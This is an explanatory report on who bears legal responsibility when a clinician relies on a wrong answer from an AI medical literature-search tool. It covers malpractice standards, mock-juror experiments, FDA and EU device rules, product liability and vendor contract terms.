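The argument would mostly be about whether the physician breached the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same situation. Relying on an unsupported citation does not by itself breach that standard. If the drug's official label gives the same dose for people on dialysis, the physician has a good defence despite the unsupported citation. If the label gives half that dose, relying on the AI answer doesn't make the mistake reasonable, because the physician could have checked the label in about a minute.

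Causation is harder to prove than it looks, because blood thinners cause bleeding at the correct dose too. American courts generally ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the injury. If *r*₀ is the risk of a bleed at the correct dose and *r*₁ the risk at the prescribed dose, the share of bleeds due to the excess is

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of harm is 5% at the right dose and 8% at the wrong one. The wrong dose then accounts for 37.5% of the harm among patients who receive it, so on those figures alone the patient would lose. The share exceeds one half only when the wrong dose more than doubles the risk. Other evidence, such as a blood test showing far too much of the drug, could still prove his case. The physician could also argue that opening the paper would have changed nothing, because no better evidence existed and any competent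 doctor would have chosen the same dose.

### Facts that would change the result

Opening the source helps the physician only if they act on what it contains. If the abstract did not mention the exclusion and the full text was behind a paywall, the physician made a reasonable effort and can say so. If the abstract stated the exclusion and the physician prescribed the dose anyway without a reason, their position is worse than if they had never opened the paper, because the warning was on their screen. A physician who noticed the mismatch, called a kidney specialist and recorded the reason for the dose would be in a strong position even after a bad outcome.

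Courts normally compare doctors with others in their own field, and an emergency physician may not notice an error that is obvious to a kidney specialist. A kidney specialist who prescribed this dose would therefore find it much harder to defend. But the emergency physician can't rely on unfamiliarity alone, because a competent doctor who is outside their field and unsure about a dangerous drug is expected to ask someone. If the dose were ten times the usual one, the doctor's specialty would hardly matter.

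If the hospital supplied the tool, the patient may be able to sue the hospital too, but the physician's duty remains. The physician can argue that relying on the tool was reasonable because the hospital chose it and told staff to use it. But if hospital policy requires staff to check sources before prescribing, the patient's lawyer could use the physician's failure to check as evidence that the reliance was unreasonable.

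The answer may also depend on which version of the standard applies. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that American law traditionally judged doctors by custom, meaning what other doctors normally do, and that some jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would do. If few clinicians open the papers an AI tool cites, a custom test would tend to protect a physician who did not open them. Under the newer test, a jury could decide that the common practice is careless. Most clinicians surveyed by Wolters Kluwer said they verify AI output, so a patient's lawyer could argue that verification is the custom.

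### Textbooks, drug labels and older software

Courts have long dealt with doctors who relied on something they had read. In American federal courts, a lawyer can read a textbook passage or journal article into evidence if the court accepts it as a reliable authority and an expert witness relies on it or is questioned about it. Clinical guidelines also usually reach the jury through experts, as evidence of the standard of care but not conclusive proof of it. In England, a doctor is normally not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts and that stands up to logical scrutiny.

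An AI answer fits poorly into these rules. It has no named author for a lawyer to question, and the tool may word it differently the next day. The papers it cites could qualify as authorities, so the experts in court would probably argue about those papers and pay little attention to the summary. If the cited clinical trial excluded dialysis patients, the reference would help the patient's case more than the physician's.

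Drug labels carry particular weight. In *Mueller v. Mueller* (1974), the Supreme Court of South Dakota upheld a jury instruction that let jurors consider a doctor's departure from a drug manufacturer's directions as evidence of negligence. The ruling does not forbid such departures, which doctors often make for good reasons, but a doctor who departed from a label because of an AI summary would need a stronger justification than the summary itself.

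Courts have issued few rulings on older decision software. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The case did not concern the standard a doctor must meet, but under its reasoning the decision rests with the doctor.

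### Whether a court has ruled on a generative AI search

As of December 2026, no court appears to have published a ruling on a clinician who relied on a generative AI literature search tool. According to Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, clinicians are generally expected to verify an algorithm's conclusions. A court may well agree, but none seems to have decided how much checking is enough.

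The absence of rulings is weak evidence of how often the tools cause harm. OpenEvidence had very few users at the start of 2024, malpractice claims often take years, and many settle without a published decision. A patient may also never learn that the doctor consulted an AI tool.

Patients have sued over advice they received directly from a chatbot. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports one such suit, which accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. No clinician was involved in giving the advice, so these suits will not settle what a clinician must check.

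In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted invented cases from ChatGPT and stood by them when challenged. The judge did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but held that they must make sure their filings are accurate. Clinicians who testify as experts face a similar problem. In KevinMD's *One hallucinated citation can end your expert witness career* (2026), Tracy Liberatore, a physician assistant turned attorney, discusses court cases in which clinical experts had relied on generative AI. A court filing is easier to check than a prescription, because its writer usually has days to do so and any lawyer can see that a cited case does not exist. Still, a judge who expects lawyers to check their references is unlikely to look favorably on a doctor who never checked.

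### Licensing bodies and professional associations

A licensing board can discipline a doctor even when the patient could not sue. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. Under that guidance, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a rationale for it, and following one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document why. The federation cannot discipline anyone, but its guidance influences the state boards that can.

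In the dialysis case, a doctor could reasonably justify the dose by saying that the label gives it and the kidney specialist agreed. Saying only that the tool cited a trial would be a weak rationale. Sam Ashoo, the Florida doctor quoted earlier on AI's confident tone, told epocrates that trusting a summary without looking at its citations means "risking your own license". That probably overstates the risk from a single unchecked answer that harmed nobody, since medical boards have limited staff and usually act on complaints. The warning is more realistic for a doctor who repeatedly skips the citations.

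The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the United Kingdom, comes to much the same position by applying its general standards. Doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make when using AI, and the council's prescribing guidance makes them responsible for every prescription they sign. Unlike the American federation, the council can bring proceedings that end a doctor's right to practise.

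In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that decision support tools should give physicians information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust", and committed to helping set standards for how such tools attribute evidence. If those standards existed, a physician could point to a tool's compliance as one reason for relying on it. The AMA has no power over licences, and its policies do not bind courts, though an expert witness could cite them.

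According to the AMA's principles on AI, a federal rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from clinical algorithms, including AI. A summary that recommended a dose using an outdated, race-adjusted kidney-function formula might cause such harm. The rule would not address the ordinary problem of a summary that relies on a trial of the wrong patients.

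### Hospitals and insurers

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, so the man on dialysis could sue the hospital without proving that it made a mistake itself. He could also claim that the hospital itself was careless, for example because it bought the tool without testing it, ignored staff reports of wrong doses or gave no training. American hospitals are often not liable for the negligence of doctors who are independent contractors, but a hospital that presents those doctors to patients as its own may still be.

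Few hospitals seem well prepared for a claim that they were careless themselves, since most clinicians in the Wolters Kluwer survey knew of no published AI policy at their workplace. A policy has legal risks as well as benefits. If it requires doctors to open every source and nobody has time to, it mainly creates evidence against them. A rule that covers only high-risk drugs, and that staff follow, would be easier to defend.

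An interviewee in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, said that after a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis it is hard to tell whether the error came from the physician or the tool. An error in a literature search should be easier to trace if the answer was saved. An expert can then compare it with the cited paper to see whether the tool misreported the paper or the physician misread the answer. Without a saved copy, the physician may be unable to prove what the answer was.

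The contract between the hospital and the vendor may decide who ultimately pays. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's new framework targets vendor indemnification clauses, which determine whether one side must cover the other's losses.

Malpractice insurance generally covers claims about a doctor's treatment of patients, regardless of which sources the doctor consulted, unless the policy contains an exclusion. In January 2026 the American insurance data company Verisk introduced standard wording that lets insurers exclude harm from generative AI, but the wording is for general business liability policies, not malpractice policies. Clinicians would be sensible to ask their insurer in writing whether their policy has a similar exclusion and whether it pays for a defence before the licensing board. GPs in England have state-backed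 cover for negligence claims in their NHS work, but it does not cover General Medical Council proceedings.

Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that few doctors choose treatments by estimating their legal risk, but that malpractice norms still influence them indirectly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' risk management.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

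With so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Tobia and colleagues ran the first major experiment in March 2020. They recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed responses from 1,356, excluding the others mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which a hospital's AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommends either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either accepts or rejects the advice. In every version, the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

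Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US and 1,358 German adults. They added 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts and do not use lay juries in these cases. The table regroups the average ratings by the dose the patient received. The article prints the second figure for German physicians as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

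| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI advised | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the American figures for 2020, agreement between the doctor and the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 whatever the AI advised. In 2023 the same two effects were 0.42 and 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the pattern held, but the benefit of agreeing with the AI was only about a third as large. The two studies used different recruitment panels and exclusion rules, so the fall may not reflect a change in public opinion.

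Both teams conclude that when the AI recommends unusual care, jurors judge accepting and rejecting the advice about equally. But they define "equal" loosely, allowing a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points here. That is more than the 0.71-point difference between accepting and rejecting standard advice in the 2023 American sample. In 2020, participants rated accepting unusual advice significantly higher than rejecting it.

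The second row, in which the doctor gives an unusual dose because the AI advised it, is closest to the dialysis case. Ratings of around 5 suggest some sympathy for such a doctor. But the story described an approved system in routine hospital use, and the doctor had no cited paper to open. A juror might be much less forgiving after learning that the doctor could have found the exclusion with one click.

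More recent experiments concern radiologists who miss something on a scan. According to 2 Minute Medicine, 1,334 U.S. adults took part in a study published in *NEJM AI*. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged a problem the radiologist missed, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient if it was a brain bleed and 78.7% if it was lung cancer. Both figures were lower when the AI had missed the problem too. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist after seeing data on how often the AI was wrong.

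The AI was right in these stories, so jurors may have punished the radiologist for ignoring a correct warning rather than for disagreeing with an AI. The effect of the error rates is encouraging for doctors because it suggests that jurors accept that AI can be wrong when someone tells them so. A physician who relied on a literature search tool would have trouble citing an error rate, since nobody has published one for such a tool at the bedside.

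The same research group also tested whether the way a radiologist worked affected jurors' verdicts. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes nearly 300 mock jurors, randomised into two groups, who judged a hypothetical case of a missed brain bleed. The AI flagged the bleed, but the radiologist missed it, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made it worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once. The mistake was the same either way, so jurors gave credit for the effort. Opening a cited paper might earn a clinician similar credit, though nobody seems to have tested this.

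These experiments concern treatment advice or image reading, not literature search. In them, the AI gives a conclusion about one patient, whereas a search tool reports what studies found. Participants also judged alone from a short written case, while real jurors hear rival experts and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, though Tobia and colleagues reasonably reply that both sides settle with the likely verdict in mind.

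### Blame for following the tool and for ignoring it

In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, some physicians expected blame if they trusted a flawed AI recommendation, but also worried about their legal position if their own assessment differed from the AI's. One psychiatrist said that if a psychiatrist trusts the machine and the patient then dies by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault".

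The experiments support this fear to some extent, because a doctor who disagrees with the AI and turns out to be wrong looks worse than one whom the AI supported. However, they measure only how jurors react once harm has occurred. The risk of being found liable also depends on how likely the harm is:

risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of liability if harm occurs.

Suppose a physician suspects that the AI's dose is too high. In this invented example, following the advice carries a 10% chance of harm and, if harm occurs, a 40% chance of liability, so the overall risk of liability is 4%. Rejecting it carries a 2% chance of harm and, if harm occurs, a 60% chance of liability, so the overall risk is 1.2%. The example illustrates why a doctor with good grounds for rejecting the advice is usually safer doing so, even if jurors are harsher on doctors who overrule a machine. Tobia and colleagues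 make the same point without numbers.

The danger is greater when the doctor has no firm view. Michael Bernstein, lead author of the *NEJM AI* study, told Bettelheim that radiologists may order extra scans to protect themselves. A clinician using a search tool might similarly follow its answer to avoid having to explain why they disagreed.

A doctor's disagreement with a search tool is less visible than disagreement with a tool that reads scans, because hospitals don't usually store literature searches in the patient's record. But OpenEvidence verifies its users and has given researchers thousands of their questions, so it evidently keeps queries, and a patient's lawyer could try to obtain them. A physician who ignored a warning about dialysis therefore can't be sure the search will stay private.

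Clinicians who avoid AI may one day face claims too, a possibility raised in American Bazaar's *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did*. Courts can require a precaution before it becomes customary. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios that could have received storm warnings, although few tugs had them. But the crew had no other way to get those warnings, whereas a doctor can find a dialysis dose on the drug label, in UpToDate or by asking a pharmacist. For now, a patient would have a much stronger claim against a doctor who never looked up the dose than against one who looked it up without AI.

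## What is the tool maker answerable for?

The man on dialysis could also sue the company whose tool gave the wrong dose. No American court seems to have decided such a claim, so the outcome would depend on how a judge applied product liability rules developed for machines and medicines. Device law applies before anyone is injured. It determines whether an AI literature search tool is a medical device, which a company must often submit to a regulator before selling.

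### Four conditions for staying outside US device law

In the United States, software intended to help diagnose or treat disease is a medical device unless an exclusion applies. In 2016, Congress created an exclusion for some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. To qualify, software must meet all four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator, explains its interpretation of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

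| Condition | Applied to a question about a blood thinner for a man on dialysis |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitoring equipment | A typed question meets this, but a tool that interpreted the man's heart tracing would not |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient details, clinical studies and guidelines | Trials, guidelines and drug labels all qualify |
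| It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | A list of suitable drugs meets this, but an instruction to prescribe one of them may not |
| It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not rely primarily on them | The physician must be able to see what evidence the answer rests on and whether it fits this patient |

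The FDA's examples of software that can meet the first three conditions include software that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers. AI literature search tools are similar, so most cases are likely to depend on the fourth condition.

Under the fourth condition, a company loses the exclusion if clinicians cannot trace a recommendation to its evidence. FDA can then require the company to show that the tool is safe and effective. Companies therefore have a regulatory as well as a medical reason to display sources.

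The US health secretary can still bring software that meets all four conditions back under device law. To do so, the secretary must find, after a public comment period, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Is a list of references enough?

FDA recommends that, beyond a bibliography, the company describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it uses and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should also show the clinician relevant unknowns, such as missing patient information.

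One of FDA's examples is software that ranks depression treatments for a patient using a database of clinical studies. The agency would regulate it as a device because the clinician cannot get the full study reports, and because the software does not identify the studies that best match the patient or point out considerations such as warnings on the drug label. In a similar cancer example that stays outside device law, the software identifies the full reports, explains how it selected the studies, summarises the strength of each and shows which best match the patient.

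AI literature search tools can have both of the gaps in the depression example. OpenEvidence may draw on the full text of a licensed journal when the doctor who clicks the link can read only the abstract. In the dialysis case, the tool cited a trial that excluded dialysis patients, and its answer did not mention the mismatch. A tool that regularly did both would risk falling under device law, although the guidance is not binding and companies may satisfy the condition in other ways.

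A reference that doesn't support the answer defeats the purpose of the condition, because the clinician who opens it is not reviewing the real basis for the recommendation. But the statutory test is what the software is intended to enable, so a single bad citation would probably not make the tool a medical device. A persistent pattern of bad citations would matter more. If a company's own tests showed that a fifth of its references did not support the text beside them, and it changed nothing, few people would believe it intended clinicians to review the evidence independently. Neither the statute nor the guidance sets an acceptable failure rate.

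The FDA adds that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design meets the condition. The CORA experiment shows why such tests may be needed, since physicians in it often accepted wrong answers even with the sources on the screen.

In FDA's view, software intended for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations and automation bias gets worse when they must act quickly. A physician choosing a long-term blood thinner usually has time to read a trial, but would not if the same man arrived bleeding heavily and the question was how to reverse the drug. Clinicians can type both questions into the same search box, and the guidance does not explain how to classify a tool that answers both.

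### What changed in January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The correction only removed leftover references to urgent decisions from the discussion of the third condition. The 6 January version made larger changes, which lawyers analysed in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) and *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026).

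The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, FDA treated such software as a device and expected a list of options instead. It still says that a specific directive fails the third condition, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington points out that FDA does not explain how to judge whether only one option is appropriate. Specialists disagree about blood thinners for people on dialysis, so an answer that named one drug as the only choice might not qualify. Gonzalez and Newberger add that FDA can withdraw this leniency whenever it considers it necessary.

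FDA also became less demanding about disclosure. It now emphasises usability and wants companies to put the details that matter most to a decision first, with more available on request. This could help clinicians, who rarely read long technical descriptions, but could leave them worse off if a company provided a trial's exclusion criteria only on request.

The revised guidance contains almost nothing about AI, although FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation. The phrase "AI/ML techniques" appears once, in a list of methods that a developer might describe. Covington notes that FDA does not address generative products such as medical chatbots for clinicians. Makers of AI literature search tools therefore have to work out for themselves how the rules apply to software that writes a new answer each time.

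### Whether an AI answer is a product

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects in what they sell. Under its strict form, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The man on dialysis would first have to show that the tool is a product, and American courts have been reluctant to treat information as one.

In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott* (1988), a nursing student injured herself by following a remedy in a nursing textbook, and a federal court in Maryland refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated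 as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

A tool maker would compare its answers to a textbook, while the patient's lawyer would compare them to an aeronautical chart. The patient's argument is reasonable because the company's own software composes the answer, whereas a publisher prints what an author has written. Clinicians also use the answer to make a specific decision about one patient.

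A ruling about a consumer chatbot suggests how a court might divide the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the chatbot's maker over the death of her teenage son, who had used it. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in its conversations. Under that approach, the man's lawyer would do better to challenge how the tool retrieves and checks evidence than to argue that one sentence was false. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind other courts.

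If a court decided the tool was not a product, the man could still sue the company for negligence, but he would have to prove the company had been careless.

### Design defects

In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. In the dialysis case, one alternative would be a program that compares the patients in the question with those in the cited trial and warns if they differ. The patient's expert would have to show that such a program was feasible when the company supplied the tool and would have caught this error.

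Courts often weigh the cost of a safeguard against the harm it would prevent. Roughly,

a safeguard is worth adding if *C* < *p* × *L*,

where *C* is its cost per answer, *p* is the chance per answer that it prevents an injury, and *L* is the average loss from an injury. Suppose, with invented figures, that the check costs one cent and an average injury costs $500,000. The check is then worth its cost if it prevents more than one injury in 50 million answers. At OpenEvidence's volume in June 2026, nearly 28 million questions, it would cost about $280,000 a month. A fair comparison would also include any harm the check does, for example by producing so many false alarms that clinicians ignore them.

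Some safeguards, such as checking references for retractions, are already cheap and well understood. A company whose tool presented a retracted trial as sound evidence would therefore struggle to argue that it had no reasonable alternative. It is harder to say what counts as a reasonable design for dealing with unsupported citations, which even the best recent models still produce.

The company would probably blame the physician for not opening the paper. That defense may fail, because a manufacturer generally has to allow for carelessness it can foresee, and experiments have made it easy to foresee that people will rely on AI answers without checking them. A jury could find that both the company and the physician caused the injury and divide the damages between them.

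### Failure to warn and the learned intermediary

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. Most clinical tools warn that their answers may contain errors, but the same warning appears under every answer, so a physician can't use it to judge whether a particular answer is wrong. If the company knew that its tool often applied trial results to patients the trials had excluded, the patient could argue that it should have warned clinicians about that weakness. Published criticism, such as the Wisconsin study of OpenEvidence, makes it harder for a company to deny knowing about a problem.

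The company would reply that it had no duty to warn the patient directly. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most American states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient's history, can weigh the risks and decides what to prescribe. The doctrine seems to fit a specialised clinical tool well, because the patient never sees the tool's answers. It remains unsettled whether the doctrine covers software that is neither a drug nor a device.

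The doctrine generally concerns warnings, so it would not end a claim over a defective design, and it protects the company only if it adequately warned the doctor. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington State's highest court held that the maker of a surgical robot also had to warn the hospital that bought it. A court that extended this reasoning to software could require companies to tell hospitals, as well as clinicians, about a tool's known weaknesses.

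The patient would also have to prove causation, which usually means showing that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did. This would be difficult if the doctor never looks at references, because such a doctor might have ignored a specific warning too.

Both the doctrine and the FDA exclusion assume that the clinician can exercise independent judgment, so a company weakens its position under both if it hides the basis for its answers or attaches references that do not support them. A company that stays outside device law also gives up a possible defence, because it has no FDA approval to rely on. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA's full premarket approval of a device can block injury claims under state law.

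### Terms of use and marketing

The companies' contracts put nearly all the responsibility on clinicians. The table covers the terms of use that OpenEvidence (2025) issued in May 2025 and UpToDate (2025) issued in December 2025, and Doximity's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 20 July 2026. It also includes claims from OpenEvidence's App Store page and Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model*.

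| | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI | Doximity's AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Educational and informational purposes only | Patient care in six places, with the clinician reviewing the output | Information only, not clinical decision support, diagnosis or treatment |
| Clinician's responsibility | Sole responsibility for evaluating and using the information | Sole responsibility for diagnosis and treatment decisions | Independent evaluation of all content |
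| Financial terms | Company's total liability limited to $100; clinician covers claims arising from use | Hospital contracts' warranties and indemnities do not apply to AI output | Liability limited to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater; clinician covers claims arising from use |
| Marketing | A cardiologist's testimonial: "a curbside consult with a team of expert physicians" | Designed to "think like a clinical colleague" | Claimed a higher rank than OpenEvidence in a test of potentially harmful advice |

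Doximity's contract conflicts most sharply with its promotion. Clinicians seem to break the agreement if they ask its tool how to treat a patient, but Doximity advertised the tool's rank in a study that tested that kind of advice.

In its terms, OpenEvidence tells users not to rely on its content in a "life-threatening or emergency medical situation". The clause appears to be meant for patients, since it includes an instruction to call 911. Under another clause, users may use the content only as their own health care provider prescribes, which makes little sense for a doctor. UpToDate has almost identical wording in its terms for non-professionals. Courts often interpret unclear contract terms against the company that wrote them, so these clauses might protect OpenEvidence less than it expects.

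Wolters Kluwer's promise that closed content eliminates hallucination is also hard to reconcile with its contract. In it, UpToDate warns that no human has reviewed the AI output and that it may contain errors. For users outside the United States, Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, Qatar and South Korea, UpToDate adds "hallucinations" to the warning, calls the tool an experimental pilot and bars its use in patient care. When launching the tool, Wolters Kluwer (2025) promised hospitals "responses they can trust", but the UpToDate user guide tells clinicians to think critically and verify independently.

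A confidentiality clause in UpToDate's terms could hinder accountability by barring users from disclosing the results of using the service, including its AI output. Read literally, the clause could stop a pharmacist from publishing a dangerous answer, or a hospital from sharing audit results, without UpToDate's permission. A court might refuse to enforce the clause in such a case, but clinicians would have to risk its being enforced.

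DynaMed (2025) similarly requires clinicians to have a human check the accuracy of its AI output. Where it has agreed to cover a customer's losses from legal claims, it covers the AI tool but not the tool's output. This excludes wrong answers, which hospitals would be most likely to want covered.

Elsevier gives more specific warnings. According to the *ClinicalKey AI Get Started Guide* (2026), ClinicalKey AI is not designed for calculations such as doses by weight. The *Elsevier Clinical Solutions Terms and Conditions of Supply* prohibit clinicians from using the company's products as calculators or to confirm that drugs are safe to mix in a drip. Clinicians can act on such warnings, but these do not cover the correctness of references, for which Elsevier advertises "real-time citation validation" in ClinicalKey AI.

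None of these contracts binds the man on dialysis, who never agreed to them. American courts generally do not let a seller use a disclaimer to defeat an injured person's product liability claim. The clauses matter more to the physician, because if the man sued OpenEvidence, the company could use the indemnity clause to ask the physician to pay its legal costs and any settlement. Courts might not enforce such a one-sided clause when the company's own mistake caused the harm, but few clinicians can have expected that a free search tool might expose them to that demand.

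Disclaimers do not settle a tool's status under device law either. FDA determines a product's intended use from the company's conduct as a whole, including its advertising. A company that markets its tool as an expert colleague cannot count on a sentence in its terms to prove that the tool is only educational.

### European product liability

The European Union is about to make claims against software companies easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether or not users pay for it. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change is a software update. Replacing the language model behind an older tool could therefore bring the tool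 under the new rules.

Injured people must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This would help someone who cannot inspect a tool's retrieval system. Companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person under the directive, so a $100 limit would have no effect on a patient's claim.

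A claim about a wrong AI summary could still fail because of the old distinction between products and information. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A tool maker would rely on this case, but the patient could answer that a newspaper merely carries advice, while the software's purpose is to produce medical answers. European courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

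The directive covers only liability for defective products. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI and fault-based claims in 2025, so a patient who alleges that a company was negligent must still rely on national law.

### European device rules and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation does not exempt software because a clinician can review the basis for its output. Visible references may make a tool safer, but they do not take it outside the rules as they can in the United States. Whether the regulation applies depends mainly on whether the manufacturer intends the software for a medical purpose, and promotional material counts as evidence of that intent, as do the instructions.

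EU guidance distinguishes simple search from software that processes medical information for the benefit of an individual patient. A program that only finds papers on blood thinners is probably not a medical device, but a tool that recommends a drug for a 74-year-old man on dialysis is much more likely to be one. In *Snitem* (2017), the Court of Justice held that software can be a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses, even if it does not act on the body.

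Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in at least class IIa, the second-lowest main risk class, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent assessment body must check it before it can be sold. This helps explain why access to these tools is patchy in Europe. OpenEvidence withdrew in April 2026, citing regulatory uncertainty, and UpToDate's ban on use in patient care covers every EU country.

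The EU's AI Act adds duties. An AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if the device rules require an independent assessment. The manufacturer must then manage risks, keep logs and design the system for human oversight, which includes helping users stay aware of automation bias. The Act originally set a deadline of 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year. The maker of a search tool that is not a device would probably not have these high-risk duties, although companies that supply general-purpose models have had separate obligations since August 2025.

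## How should responsibility be divided?

A patient harmed by a wrong AI answer will usually find it easiest to sue the clinician and the hospital. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, explain why this is so in England. To win a product liability claim, the patient must prove a defect in software that is hard to inspect. A negligence claim against a doctor needs less evidence, and the doctor's employer has the money to pay. These practical reasons for choosing a defendant don't show that the clinician could have prevented the error.

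### Five proposals

Some groups want clinicians to keep full responsibility, as they do when they consult a textbook. In August 2026, groups representing doctors, hospitals and industry wrote to California's senators that health professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility" when they use AI decision support (letter published by the California Hospital Association, 2026). US Senator Cynthia Lummis similarly argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals must verify a system's output and stand behind their advice. The best argument for this position is that it gives one identifiable person a strong reason to check before treating the patient.

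The resolution *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) reprints AMA policies that assign liability to whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and avert harm. The policies also exempt physicians who have no reason to know of concerns about a tool's quality or safety. Together, they would often hold the maker liable for defects that a clinician could not reasonably detect.

Another option is for the hospital that chose the tool to compensate the patient first and then recover money from the maker. This spares the patient from having to work out whose software failed, and the hospital is able to test the tool before buying it, negotiate the contract and train staff. The AMA supports a narrower version, in which an organisation that mandates an AI tool bears all the liability if the mandate stops people from reducing the risk. Making the hospital pay first works poorly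 when clinicians choose the tool themselves, as many did when they signed up to OpenEvidence individually.

Hospitals and AI makers can also divide responsibility by contract, but they find it difficult. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents, which act with less supervision than a search tool. A clinician who accepts the terms of a free tool has no bargaining power. A statute could set rules that no contract overrides. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review of a different use of AI, favours strict liability spread among the parties.

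Finally, a no-fault fund would pay injured patients without proof that anyone was careless. New Zealand already does this for injuries from medical treatment. Lawton and colleagues describe a related proposal by Smith and Fotheringham, in which clinicians and software companies would share the risk through an insurance pool. Arguments about causation would continue under a fund. New Zealand's scheme excludes the ordinary consequences of treatment, so a patient who bled while taking a blood thinner might still have to show that the wrong dose caused the bleeding.

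### Three errors, and who could have prevented them

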